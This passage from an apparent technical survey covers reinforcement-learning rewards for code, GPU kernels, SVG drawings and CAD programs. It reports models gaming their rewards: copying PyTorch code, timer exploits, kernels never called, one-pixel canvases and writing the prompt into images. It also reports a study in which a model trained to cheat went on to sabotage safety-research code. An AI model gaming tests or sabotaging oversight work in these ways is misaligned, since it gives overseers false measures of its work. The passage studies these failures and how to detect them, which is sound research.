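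The weights do not solve the problem of the program that always prints True. In the group above, it is the only program that passes the tests for 9, 15 and 21, so those tests are treated as hard and given more weight. It would earn 0.73, more than the 0.61 for the program that checks for even numbers. It would work better here to reward a program only when it gets both a prime and a non-prime right, because a program that always gives the same answer would then earn nothing.

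Wang and colleagues compared the rewards on Python problems, allowing the model up to four attempts with feedback in between:

| Reward | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| Share passed | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| Share passed, plus all or nothing | 35.8% | 32.0% |
| New weights | 37.6% | 31.1% |
| New weights, plus all or nothing | 40.4% | 33.1% |

With the all-or-nothing reward, 60–70% of groups gave no training signal, while with VeRPO less than 25% did so for most of training. Rewarding the share of tests passed also reduced the number of such groups but still did slightly worse than the all-or-nothing reward, so more signal is not enough if it pushes the model in the wrong direction. About three of the 8.8 points that VeRPO gained on Codeforces came from other changes, such as no longer dividing by the standard deviation. When the model had only one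 attempt, VeRPO's average gain over six benchmarks was 1.3 points.

### Five rewards on the same problems

Comparisons between papers usually mix several differences at once. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, made the reward the main variable. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on the same 1,438 hard Python problems. Two of them, Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder, write from left to right. DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which start from a masked text and fill it in over many passes. Averaging the changes over the five test scores that the paper reports for each model gives, in percentage points:

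| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer contains code | −0.7 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| Code parses | +0.3 | −0.2 | −8.8 | −0.2 |
| Similarity to a reference solution | −1.3 | +0.4 | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| Score from a static checker | −1.1 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +2.5 |
| Share of tests passed | +1.5 | +0.4 | −1.7 | +0.6 |

The static checker, Pylint, looks for undefined names, unreachable code and poor style without running the program. It gave the best results on three of the four models, and training the two left-to-right models with it took about half as long as with tests. This is encouraging for DSLs that have a rule-based checker but no tests. However, most of the differences are small (a single HumanEval problem changes the score by 0.6 points), and the paper reports only one run for each combination. The clearest result is that rewarding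 DiffuCoder merely for code that parses made it much worse.

Adding the rewards together did not help reliably either. Every combination lowered DiffuCoder's HumanEval score, from 65.2% to between 47.6% and 58.5%. Introducing the rewards one after another, from easiest to hardest, limited the loss. It is hard to say whether diffusion itself makes models so sensitive, because the diffusion models also had a length limit of 256 tokens instead of 2,048. The study also has no all-or-nothing test reward, so it does not show whether partial credit helps.

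### How many wrong programs pass

All of these rewards treat a program as correct if it passes every test. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) found that the original tests accepted, on average, 8.27% of the programs known to be wrong, and that adding generated tests reduced this to 2.11%. But stricter tests can also reject correct programs. On 134 of the 257 problems with generated tests, fewer of the known correct programs passed than with the original tests alone.

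*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a lower figure. Of 216 repaired programs that had passed the benchmark's own tests, the official judge of the website LeetCode rejected four, or 1.85%. But this is a share of the programs that passed, whereas the 8.27% is a share of the wrong programs. The difference matters most when a model rarely succeeds, as in a rare language:

| Correct programs among all attempts | Wrong programs the tests accept | Wrong programs among those rewarded |
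|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.27% | 8% |
| 50% | 2.11% | 2% |
| 5% | 8.27% | 61% |
| 5% | 2.11% | 29% |

With the same tests, a weak model can receive most of its rewards for wrong programs. The true figures for rare languages are probably lower, because many wrong programs in those languages do not compile and so cannot pass any test. But as the model learns the grammar, more of its wrong programs compile and may pass the tests.

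Even large collections of tests miss some errors. *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, found that every model's score fell as the number of tests grew. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) describes 4,013 accepted contest submissions that gave a wrong answer or crashed on at least one set of tests. Tests from five coding agents together caught 96.4% of these submissions, while 41 failed only when the researchers reran the official tests. These raw counts do not measure the error rate of contest judges.

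Having many tests does not help if they all check the same thing. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which examines repairs to real software projects, distinguishes tests that never run the changed code from tests that run it but accept a result that only looks right. It has a model write plausible but wrong repairs that pass the existing tests, and then write new tests that reject them. These wrong repairs closely resemble the false outputs in SpecRL, and the method would suit a DSL whose few specialists know the typical mistakes. The new tests still need checking against several correct programs, because few programs pass a test with a wrong expected answer, and VeRPO's weights would therefore give that test extra influence.

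### How far rare languages lag behind

Models' performance now varies less between common programming languages than it used to, but differences remain. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) converted the Python benchmark LiveCodeBench to twelve languages in much the same way as *Agnostics*, and tested 24 open models on problems published between February and May 2025. Averaged over all models, 48% of first attempts were correct in Python and less than 29% in Scala.

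| Model | Python | Java | Rust | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 74.0% | 73.9% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1% | 70.4% | 70.5% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3% | 67.8% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 40.8% | 2.8% | 6.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 scores only slightly lower outside Python, while OpenReasoning-Nemotron loses nearly all of its score in Rust, so the lag depends heavily on the model's training. Some of the lag may also come from the input and output format. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 28.8% of the problems in TypeScript but only 6.3% in JavaScript. TypeScript is JavaScript with added type declarations, so a model that can write one should be able to write the other, and the JavaScript failures may have more to do with reading input than with solving problems. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar input and output conventions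 can lower the scores.

None of the twelve languages is truly rare, and most of those in *Agnostics* aren't either. According to *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026), Python has about 21.5 million public code repositories, Lua 517,000 and Julia 81,000. Many DSLs have far less public code than even Julia, and Dafny and Ludii have only about a thousand usable programs each.

Esoteric programming languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles and hardly anyone uses, are a better comparison for such languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) gave the same 80 problems to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best model solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any esoteric language. The gap should be smaller for a well-designed DSL, because esoteric languages are deliberately awkward, whereas a DSL is supposed to make its task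 easier. GPT-5.5's nearly flawless syntax in four small DSLs also suggests a smaller gap.

Coding agents, which can run and revise programs, can also work around an unfamiliar language by writing a program that writes or transforms other programs. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) found that agents use this technique, called metaprogramming. An agent might, for example, write a Python program that produces the code in the esoteric language. The scores of the six agents in the study differed far more on EsoLang-Bench than on common coding benchmarks, where the newest agents were already close to the maximum. Stronger models have come out since, so the 11.2% is weak evidence of what agents can do now. For a DSL, this approach could produce programs like porch-light rule E, which pass every test but are unpleasant to maintain.

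## GPU kernels and robot programs: putting speed, safety and style into the reward

A program can pass every test and still be too slow to use. This matters most for GPU kernels. A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs thousands of small calculations at once, and a kernel is a function that runs on it. Language models spend most of their computing time in kernels, so faster ones save a lot of money. Many programmers write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's low-level programming system. Triton is a newer DSL with Python syntax, whose compiler takes care of much of the hardware detail. This Triton kernel adds two lists of numbers and replaces negative sums with zero:

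```
@triton.jit
def add_relu(x, y, out, n, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
    i = tl.program_id(0) * BLOCK + tl.arange(0, BLOCK)
    ok = i < n
    s = tl.load(x + i, mask=ok) + tl.load(y + i, mask=ok)
    tl.store(out + i, tl.maximum(s, 0.0), mask=ok)
```

Many copies of the kernel run in parallel, each on its own block of numbers. PyTorch, the usual Python library for such work, would by default run two kernels. The first reads two lists and writes their sum, and the second reads the sum back and writes the result, for a total of five passes through memory. The fused kernel above needs only three. Such simple operations spend most of their time moving data to and from memory, so the fused kernel can be up to about 1.7 times as fast.

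A trainer can check a kernel's correctness by comparing its output with PyTorch's on random inputs. Speed has to be measured, and it depends on the GPU, the input size and whatever else the machine is running. Even two runs of the same kernel rarely take exactly the same time.

### One reward for correctness and speed

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to rewrite PyTorch code with Triton kernels. They began with SFT on 8,000 conversations in which GPT-5 wrote a kernel, saw how it ran and revised it. During reinforcement learning the model had three attempts at each task, with similar feedback in between. Each attempt earned

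$$R = C + C\cdot\min\left(\frac{T_{\text{ref}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}},\,3\right)$$

where $C$ is 1 for a correct kernel and 0 for any other, and the fraction compares PyTorch's running time with the kernel's. A wrong kernel earns nothing, however fast it is. A correct one earns 2 if it only matches PyTorch's speed, 3 if it is twice as fast, and never more than 4. The cap limits the damage from a faulty measurement. To keep the measurements clean, each GPU ran one task at a time, and the timer started only after some warm-up runs.

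The model often wrote a kernel only for a trivial step, such as a summation, and left the rest to PyTorch. In one case its kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU time. Liu and colleagues call this "lazy optimization", and their reward formula helps to explain it. A trivial kernel that always works gets a reward of about 2. An ambitious one that is 1.2 times as fast gets 2.2 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected reward is higher only if the model gets it right more than 91% of the time.

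They therefore added a third term to the reward for correct kernels, the share of GPU time spent running the model's own kernels. With this term, an ambitious kernel that covers 86% of the time, as one of theirs did, gets a reward of about 3.06 and is worth attempting if it succeeds at least 65% of the time. They also discarded training attempts where this share was below 30%.

The main test was KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 PyTorch tasks. Level 2 contains 100 tasks that combine several operations. The table gives the share of kernels that were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch, or as torch.compile, PyTorch's optimizing compiler:

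| Level 2 of KernelBench | Against ordinary PyTorch | Against torch.compile |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model after SFT | 5.6% | – |
| 8B model after reinforcement learning | 20.0% | 0.8% |
| 14B model after reinforcement learning | 25.6% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.6% | 3.6% |

The small models performed nearly as well as two leading models of 2025. But for all of these models, an existing compiler already provides most of the speed-up automatically.

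### Milestones instead of raw speed-up

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, built that compiler into the reward. A wrong kernel earns −1 and a correct one 1. It earns 2 if it is more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch, and 3 if it also beats torch.compile by that margin. After training with this reward, 96.8% of the model's kernels were faster than torch.compile, compared with 60.4% when the reward was the raw speed-up. The average speed-up was also higher, at 2.11 against 1.25. (These figures count the best kernel from as many as 200 turns, and the model has 230 billion parameters, so they say little about how *Dr. Kernel* compares.)

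The stepped reward produced the faster kernels, which is surprising because it gives no extra credit for speed-ups beyond 5%. Dai and colleagues explain that raw speed-ups depend too much on the task. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a kernel that ran 64 times as fast as the original because one of the two matrices it multiplied was diagonal, which made most of the arithmetic unnecessary. If the reward were the raw speed-up, that kernel would count about as much as 58 kernels that each ran 1.1 times as fast.

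The 5% margin also absorbs small timing errors. Using the median of several runs limits the effect of an occasional slow run. If five runs of the reference program take 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 4.9 milliseconds, the mean is 1.8 but the median is 1.0. Judged by the mean, an unchanged copy that takes 1.0 milliseconds in every run would look 1.8 times as fast. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a reward based on the median of five runs. The reward rises with the logarithm of the speed-up, so going from 8 to 16 times as fast adds no more than going from 1 to 2. It stops rising at 16.

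*TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the rewards for speed and correctness to different parts of the model's answer. The model writes a plan before it writes the code. The speed-up determines the reward for the plan's tokens, and correctness determines the reward for the code's, so the code's tokens are not penalized for correctly implementing a slow plan. With ten attempts per task, the model solved 78 of KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks, compared with 65 to 75 when all tokens shared one mixture of the two rewards, a small lead over the best mixture.

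### Kernels that only look fast

All of these rewards assume that a kernel with the right output has done the work. Several teams found that their models had learned otherwise:

| | What earned the reward | What the model produced instead |
|---|---|---|
| *Kevin* | Right output and high speed | The PyTorch reference, copied or wrapped |
| *AutoTriton* | Right output and a Triton kernel in the text | A kernel that the program never calls |
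| *CUDA-L1* | Measured speed of a correct program | Work that the timer did not see |
| *iCoder-27B* | Right output and a Triton kernel | A kernel that merely copies data, or a wrapper around PyTorch |

In *CUDA-L1*, 82 of 250 programs exploited the timer, producing a reported 18-fold speed-up although the calculations ran no faster than before. Li and colleagues warn that noticing such behaviour often takes careful human inspection. After they changed the timing procedure, the finished system reached an average speed-up of 3.12 times. A few kernels with very large gains raised that average well above the median of 1.42.

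*Kevin* (2025) offers an explanation for the copying, which was frequent in a 7-billion-parameter model. If the task is too hard for the model, copies may be the only answers that earn a reward. When one copy is the only rewarded answer in a GRPO group of 16, it gets an advantage of +3.9, the same as a genuine solution would have received. The team switched to a stronger model and gave no reward to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made operations.

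*AutoTriton* (2025) had a rule against cheating from the start, but the rule looked only at the text of the program. Woo and colleagues later rescored its answers with a stricter check, which combines rules with a model judge and rejects programs that leave the core calculation to PyTorch. They counted a Level 2 task as solved if at least one of ten attempts passed:

| Level 2 of KernelBench | Without the stricter check | With it |
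|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 94% | 1% |
| TritonRL, first version | 77% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, no Triton training | 56% | 0% |

AutoTriton's apparent success on these tasks came almost entirely from PyTorch. The models in the last two rows had no reinforcement learning on kernels but also relied on PyTorch, so that training is not the only cause. Most programmers would leave the hard part to a library too, and the models had presumably seen a lot of code that does this.

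How much of this counts as cheating depends on the rules. Liu and colleagues recorded which Triton kernels ran, and rejected a program only if none did. By that lenient standard, 30.6% of AutoTriton's Level 2 kernels were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch. *iCoder-27B* (2026) reports that banning delegation to PyTorch on every task was too strict, because it also rejected valid KernelBench solutions that replaced only some operations and were truly faster. Its team then limited the ban to tasks that forbid delegation.

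With the check from *Dr. Kernel*, the share of hacked answers from the 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 20% to 3% during training. Without it, the 8-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about 50 steps. *DRTriton* (2026) uses a cruder test that replaces each kernel with one that does nothing. If the output is still correct, the program did not depend on the kernel.

A detected exploit should receive zero reward, because a partial deduction is too weak. If a successful exploit receives 1 and the penalty is 0.3, the remaining 0.7 is still more than the 0 for a legitimate kernel that fails, so training continues to favour the exploit. *iCoder-27B* gives this reason for setting the reward to zero.

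Agents that optimize kernels over many rounds find such loopholes too. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes agents whose code bypassed the timer or exploited the benchmark's repeated runs of the same calculation. Its test environment checks for tampering with the timer, waits for hidden work to finish, and makes fresh copies of the inputs so that a program can't reuse stored results. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) instead places each kernel inside the software that serves a language model and measures how quickly and accurately the whole model answers, so the measured time includes work that the kernel's own timer would miss.

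### What cheating does to the rest of the model

The kernel studies can rarely measure how much harm cheating does, because they have no perfect judge to compare with. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes an experiment outside coding in which the researchers could calculate the true reward of every answer and trained models with deliberately faulty versions of that reward. One faulty version led the model to pad its answers, and in every repetition the true reward ended up lower than after training with the exact reward. The usual summary score did not reveal the padding.

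Learning to cheat on code can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported training a model on documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then on real tasks where such cheating worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests for deception and other misbehaviour that the training had never rewarded. When working on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Preference training on chat-like requests restored good behaviour in conversation, but the model still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting helped more. The model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

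In this case, the preferences the model learned from conversations did not carry over to its work as a coding agent, and testing it only in conversation would not have revealed this.

### Measured speed for ordinary code

In *RLPF* (July 2026), short for reinforcement learning from performance feedback, Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) applied a speed reward to ordinary code in six languages, mostly C++. Every task comes with a slow baseline program and a fast one by an expert. If $T_b$, $T_r$ and $T_c$ are the running times of the baseline, the expert's program and the model's, the model closes this share of the gap:

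$$g = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{T_b - T_c}{T_b - T_r},\,0,\,1\right)$$

A correct program earns $g$, plus 0.16 if it beats the baseline and another 0.10 if it matches the expert, with a minimum of 0.15. Suppose the baseline takes 10 seconds, the expert's program 2 and the model's 6. The model's program closes half the gap between the baseline and the expert, so $g$ is 0.5 and the reward is 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.66. On a task where the times are 10, 9 and 9.5 milliseconds, the reward is also 0.66, although the model's program is only 1.05 times as fast as the baseline, compared with 1.67 times in the first example. A failed program earns between −0.05 and 0.10, depending on whether the model produced no program at all or one that doesn't compile, crashes or gives the wrong output.

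The team trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on 1,413 tasks and tested it on 306 others:

| Reward | Correct | Faster than the baseline | As fast as the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.1% | 8.2% | 5.6% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% | 16.3% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% | 17.6% |
| Full reward | 54.6% | 46.4% | 25.8% |
| Full reward without the expert bonus | 39.9% | 31.0% | 19.6% |
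| Full reward without grades for failures | 39.5% | 31.0% | 19.0% |

When trained with a reward for correctness alone, the model learned to write working programs, but more than a third of them were no faster than the baseline. With the full reward, 15% were no faster. The ablation results are harder to believe. Removing a bonus of 0.10 for matching the expert lowered correctness by almost 15 points and left the model well below the one trained with no speed reward. Each reward was tested in only one training run, so much of that difference may be due to chance, and Jing and colleagues write that the figures cannot show that each component is necessary. On unfamiliar problems that the model could solve both before and after training, its programs became 3.9% faster.

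They timed each program only once during training, and GRPO can turn the resulting timing noise into a full-sized update. Suppose all eight programs in a group are copies of the 10-second baseline, and by chance four take 9.9 seconds and four take 10.1. The first four earn 0.1725 and the others 0.15. Standard GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which is tiny here, so the advantages become +1 and −1. With the 5% margin from *CUDA Agent*, all eight would earn the same reward and the update would be zero.

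*Performance-Aligned LLMs for Generating Fast HPC Code*, a separate March 2026 paper by Nichols, Polasam and colleagues on parallel code for scientific computing, also calls its method RLPF. The method uses PPO and has no expert programs as targets. A wrong answer to a contest problem scores −1, and a correct one scores the median running time of earlier submissions divided by its own running time, minus 1. A correct program that takes ten times the median therefore scores −0.9, barely more than a wrong one. For problems without tests, a learned reward model supplies the score, and nothing checks whether the program is correct. Even so, the average speed-up of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's code rose from 0.9 to 1.6 for serial programs, and from 1.9 to 4.5 for programs that share work among eight processor cores.

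### Robot programs and a reward with many terms

Speed is only one of the things a user might want besides correctness. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, a paper listed at the ICML conference, propose a reward that trainers can assemble for each domain:

$$R_t = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(t)$$

Here $r_k(t)$ is the score of the token at position $t$ on criterion $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. Syntax, a linter and the KL penalty are always included, and the trainer adds criteria for the task, such as unit tests. The linter, a static checker like Pylint, looks for common errors and possible security holes. If it finds a fault, the penalty goes to the tokens responsible. A test result has no such location, so it counts equally for every token of code. The team chose these weights for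 two experiments:

| Term | Python tasks | Robot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linter | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Data-flow match | 0.1 | – |
| Unit tests | 0.7 | – |
| Robot simulator | – | 0.8 |
| KL penalty | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both experiments trained Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, using PPO. On the Python tasks of MBPP, correct first attempts rose from 46.0% to 65.3%. The robot programs are also in Python, but they control a service robot through a small fixed set of commands, much like a DSL. The simulator rejects actions that are physically impossible, such as driving to a place the robot can't reach. The results for 80 tasks were:

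| Model | Python error | Impossible action | Ran, task not done | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B before training | 77 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5B after training | 11 | 28 | 27 | 14 |
| 7B without this training | 5 | 19 | 26 | 30 |

The paper's headline 51% reduction in execution failures refers to the 41 programs that ran, only 14 of which did what the user had asked. An idle robot, like the idle porch-light rule, would score well if the simulator checked only for impossible actions. The simulator also tracks the state of the task, but the paper does not specify how much that contributed to the reward.

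Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues ran no ablations, which they leave to future work, so it is unclear whether the linter or the token-level rewards helped, or whether the tests and the simulator alone would have achieved as much. They also give no separate results for style or security, so the experiments do not show that the code became tidier or safer. If every token receives the full reward, a longer program can collect more in total, a problem they leave open.

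### When a tidy wrong program wins

Adding up the terms has a further risk, which the following invented weights illustrate. One program is neat and quick but gives the wrong answer. The other is slow and badly written, but it works:

| | Weight | Neat, fast and wrong | Messy, slow and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Parses | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Style | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Speed | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 |
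| **Weighted sum** | | **0.60** | **0.58** |
| **Sum counted only if the tests pass** | | **0** | **0.58** |

The tests have the largest weight, but the other terms together outweigh them. Speed is especially easy to get wrong because a program that skips the work is always fast. The two rewards differ by only 0.02, but in a GRPO group of these two programs, the wrong one gets an advantage of +1 and the right one gets −1. If the other terms count only once the tests have passed, the signs are reversed. *Dr. Kernel* and *TritonRL* multiply the speed-up by correctness for this reason.

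A plain sum is also safe if the tests weigh more than all the other terms combined. The Python weights above meet this condition if every score lies between 0 and 1, since a wrong program can get at most 0.3 and a correct one gets at least 0.7. But the test score must be all or nothing. If it were the share of tests passed, a program that passes 90% of them and gets full marks on the other terms would score 0.63 + 0.3 = 0.93, while a correct program with a poor linter score and an unusual data flow might score only 0.8.

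If only correct programs earn a reward, a model that never writes one learns nothing. Jing and colleagues compromise by ranking failed programs but scoring all of them below the worst correct one. However, when every program in a group fails, GRPO still pushes the model towards programs that run and print something wrong, much like the "draft" answers that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues saw.

Some criteria should be conditions for earning any reward. Breaking a safety rule, for example, should set the reward to zero, just as a failed test does. Otherwise, a robot program that completes its task by driving the robot into someone could offset the reward lost for the collision with high scores for speed or style.

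## Drawing and design languages: programs judged by how the result looks

A robot program is correct if the robot completes its task, but a drawing program only has to produce the right picture. SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) is a common language for icons, logos and diagrams on the web. An SVG program lists shapes, and a renderer paints them in order, with later shapes covering earlier ones. This program draws a crescent moon from two discs:

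```
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 100">
  <rect width="100" height="100" fill="navy"/>
  <circle cx="50" cy="50" r="26" fill="gold"/>
  <circle cx="67" cy="50" r="25" fill="navy"/>
</svg>
```

The `viewBox` sets up a canvas of 100 by 100 units. The program paints a dark blue square, then a gold disc, then a blue disc that hides more than half of the gold one. Another program draws the same picture by tracing outlines:

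```
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 100">
  <path d="M0 0H100V100H0Z" fill="navy"/>
  <path d="M60 26A26 26 0 1 0 60 74A25 25 0 0 1 60 26" fill="gold"/>
</svg>
```

If the last radius in the disc program is 95 instead of 25, the blue disc hides the whole moon and the picture is a plain blue square. As in the porch-light example, a reward for textual overlap with the disc program would rank this faulty version far above the correct outline program. Supervised fine-tuning has a similar weakness, because it trains the model to predict the reference token by token. *Back2Struct* (2026), which converts pictures of diagrams into SVG, uses reinforcement learning for this reason.

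### Comparing pictures instead of text

A renderer can turn each program a model writes into a picture, and a trainer can compare that picture with a target. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way to convert images into SVG, using a weighted sum of several terms as the reward.

The pixel term first rescales both images so that their pixel values have mean 0 and variance 1. With $N$ pixel values, it is

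$$R_{\text{img}} = \mathrm{clip}\Big(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\,\big\|I_{\text{target}} - I_{\text{drawn}}\big\|^2,\ -1,\ 1\Big)$$

After this rescaling, the average squared difference equals $2 - 2c$, where $c$ is the correlation between the two images, so the reward is $2c - 1$ unless the correlation is negative. A perfect copy gets a reward of 1, and a drawing with a correlation of 0.5 gets 0. A drawing that is evenly paler than the original can also get 1. A variant compares only the edges in the two images, which it thickens and blurs so that a slightly misplaced line still gets some reward.

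Another term uses DreamSim, which combines three image-recognition models to measure overall resemblance. (The printed formula, 1 − 2 × similarity, would punish resemblance, so the value in it is presumably a distance.) The last term concerns length. If the original program has $L$ tokens and the model's has $\ell$, it is

$$R_{\text{len}} = 1 - \left(\frac{\max(0,\ \ell - L/2)}{L}\right)^2$$

with a minimum of −1. A program as long as the original earns 0.75, one half as long earns 1, and one twice as long earns −1.

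The team first trained its models with supervised fine-tuning on 1.7 million pairs of images and SVG programs. It then ran GRPO on about 16,000 complex images, with 64 attempts per image and no KL penalty or division by the standard deviation. At test time, the models wrote five programs per image, and the team kept the one with the lowest pixel error.

| | Pixel error | Tokens compared with the original |
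|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B before training | 23.10 | 765 fewer |
| After SFT | 8.60 | 2,800 more |
| After SFT and GRPO | 4.01 | 248 more |
| GPT-4o | 16.92 | 1,300 fewer |
| VTracer, a tracing tool | 4.25 | 12,900 more |
| LIVE, a shape-fitting method | 2.22 | 18,300 more |

GRPO more than halved the error that remained after SFT and removed most of the excess length. As with Ludii, SFT had to come first, since GRPO without it only reduced the error to 14.23.

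The choice of visual measure mattered much less. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, every combination of rewards lowered the error from 7.48 to between 4.50 and 4.90. The 7-billion-parameter model's pixel error on a separate set of icons rose from 6.16 to 7.38 after GRPO, although a measure of overall resemblance improved. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the higher pixel error to thin black lines, where a tiny shift changes many pixels. Such a shift hardly matters in an icon, but *Chart2SVG* (2026) points out that a small error in a chart's marks or labels can change the data it shows.

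### Pictures of one pixel

The models also learned ways to raise the reward without drawing better. The renderer originally took the picture's size from the model's program, and the model learned to declare a canvas of one unit by one unit. The software then shrank the target image to match, which removed nearly all the detail the drawing had to reproduce. The team fixed this by always rendering at the original image's size.

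In some runs the programs kept getting shorter until they were useless. The length term encourages this at first, because a program that leaves out half of the original scores higher on length than a complete one. Starting the term's weight at 0.1 and raising it later in training prevented this. The finished models still sometimes fail on very complicated images and repeat the same commands.

Drawing from a written request is harder to score because there is no target picture. A common measure is CLIP, a model that estimates how well an image fits a text. When the reward included the CLIP score, the model being trained learned to write the request into the picture as a label. A picture containing only the words "crescent moon" can score well. Rodriguez and colleagues removed such text before scoring and added a judge based on a vision-language model, which can process both images and text.

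### Automatic scores and human taste

In *RULER*, Ran, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how well such scores match people's judgements. People rated 900 SVG pictures that three language models had drawn for the same 300 requests. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.55 with CLIP's scores, 0.61 with an aesthetic classifier's, and 0.79 with those of a vision-language judge that followed a rubric, a list of criteria to score one by one. Excluding ties, the rubric-based judge ordered about 88% of pairs as people did, compared with 76% for CLIP. *SVGauge* (2025) also found that CLIP and three other common measures ranked SVG generators poorly, perhaps because the measures' training data contained few SVG images.

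These figures probably overstate how well the scores would work in training. The three models ranged from Qwen3-8B to Claude Opus 4.6, so many pairs must have been easy to rank. GRPO would use the scores to rank drawings by the same model, which are likely to be closer in quality.

Ran and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with different rewards. In the RULER method, Claude Opus 4.6 writes six criteria for each request, covering content, form and style, and a judge scores every drawing against them. A separate judge with a general rubric gave the final scores. On requests for icons, the results were:

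| Reward | Aesthetic score | Rubric score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 4.42 | 0.395 | 300 |
| CLIP, aesthetic and human-preference scores | 6.21 | 0.262 | 6,300 |
| One rubric for all requests | 4.79 | 0.591 | 300 |
| A rubric for each request | 4.87 | 0.683 | 700 |

When trained with the three conventional scores as its reward, the model covered the icons with overlapping strokes and repeated decorations, which raised the aesthetic classifier's score but made the drawings worse. One of the three scores came from a model trained to predict human preferences for images, so a learned preference score does not prevent reward hacking if it was trained on a different kind of picture.

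Models can exploit rubrics too. When the team tried a stricter rubric without the style criteria, the model began writing words from the request into its pictures, even though the reward penalized this.

In a blind comparison on 150 requests, people preferred the RULER model's drawings in 122 cases and those of the untrained Qwen3-8B in 14. Against VectorFusion, which optimizes each drawing separately, the result was 73 to 64, a difference that could easily be chance. Excluding ties, people preferred RULER to Qwen3-32B in 66% of cases and to OmniSVG, a specialist model, in 67%. Yet on illustrations, Qwen3-32B had a rubric score of 0.651 and OmniSVG only 0.288. The improvement measured by the rubric was therefore real, but the size of a score difference is a poor guide to how strongly people prefer one model's drawings.

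### Machine parts scored from one angle

Computer-aided design (CAD) programs describe solid objects, such as machine parts. Many do this by drawing a flat outline and extending it into a solid. Different programs can produce the same object. For example, a designer can make a plate with a hole by drawing the hole in the outline before extending it, or by making a solid plate and then cutting the hole.

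Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-CAD Generation Through Infusing Visual Feedback in Large Language Models*, trained a system called CADFusion to write such programs from descriptions. They began by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 20,000 pairs of descriptions and programs. GPT-4o had drafted the descriptions and people had corrected them. The team then repeated these steps five times:

1. The model wrote five programs for each of 1,000 descriptions, and a CAD program turned them into pictures.
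2. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters gave each picture a score from 0 to 10 for its overall shape, the number of components and their arrangement.
3. The team discarded invalid and poor results and paired higher-scoring programs with lower-scoring ones for the same description, which gave about 1,500 pairs.
4. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO, then fine-tuned it again on the original programs.

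Without the final fine-tuning in each round, 88.9% of the model's programs failed to produce a solid, compared with 6.2% for the finished system. The choice of pairs probably contributed to the high failure rate. CADFusion's pairs contained no invalid programs, so the model could not learn from them to avoid such programs. The Siemens pipeline for controller code, by contrast, treated non-compiling programs as losers.

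GPT-4o, acting as the final judge, gave the finished system an average of 8.96 out of 10, compared with 7.69 for the model with only the initial fine-tuning. Six people also ranked the results for about 50 descriptions:

| | GPT-4o's score (higher is better) | Average human rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| CADFusion | 8.96 | 1.86 |
| CADFusion before visual feedback | 7.69 | 2.03 |
| Text2CAD, an earlier system | 2.01 | 2.97 |
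| GPT-4o with eight examples | 5.13 | 3.22 |

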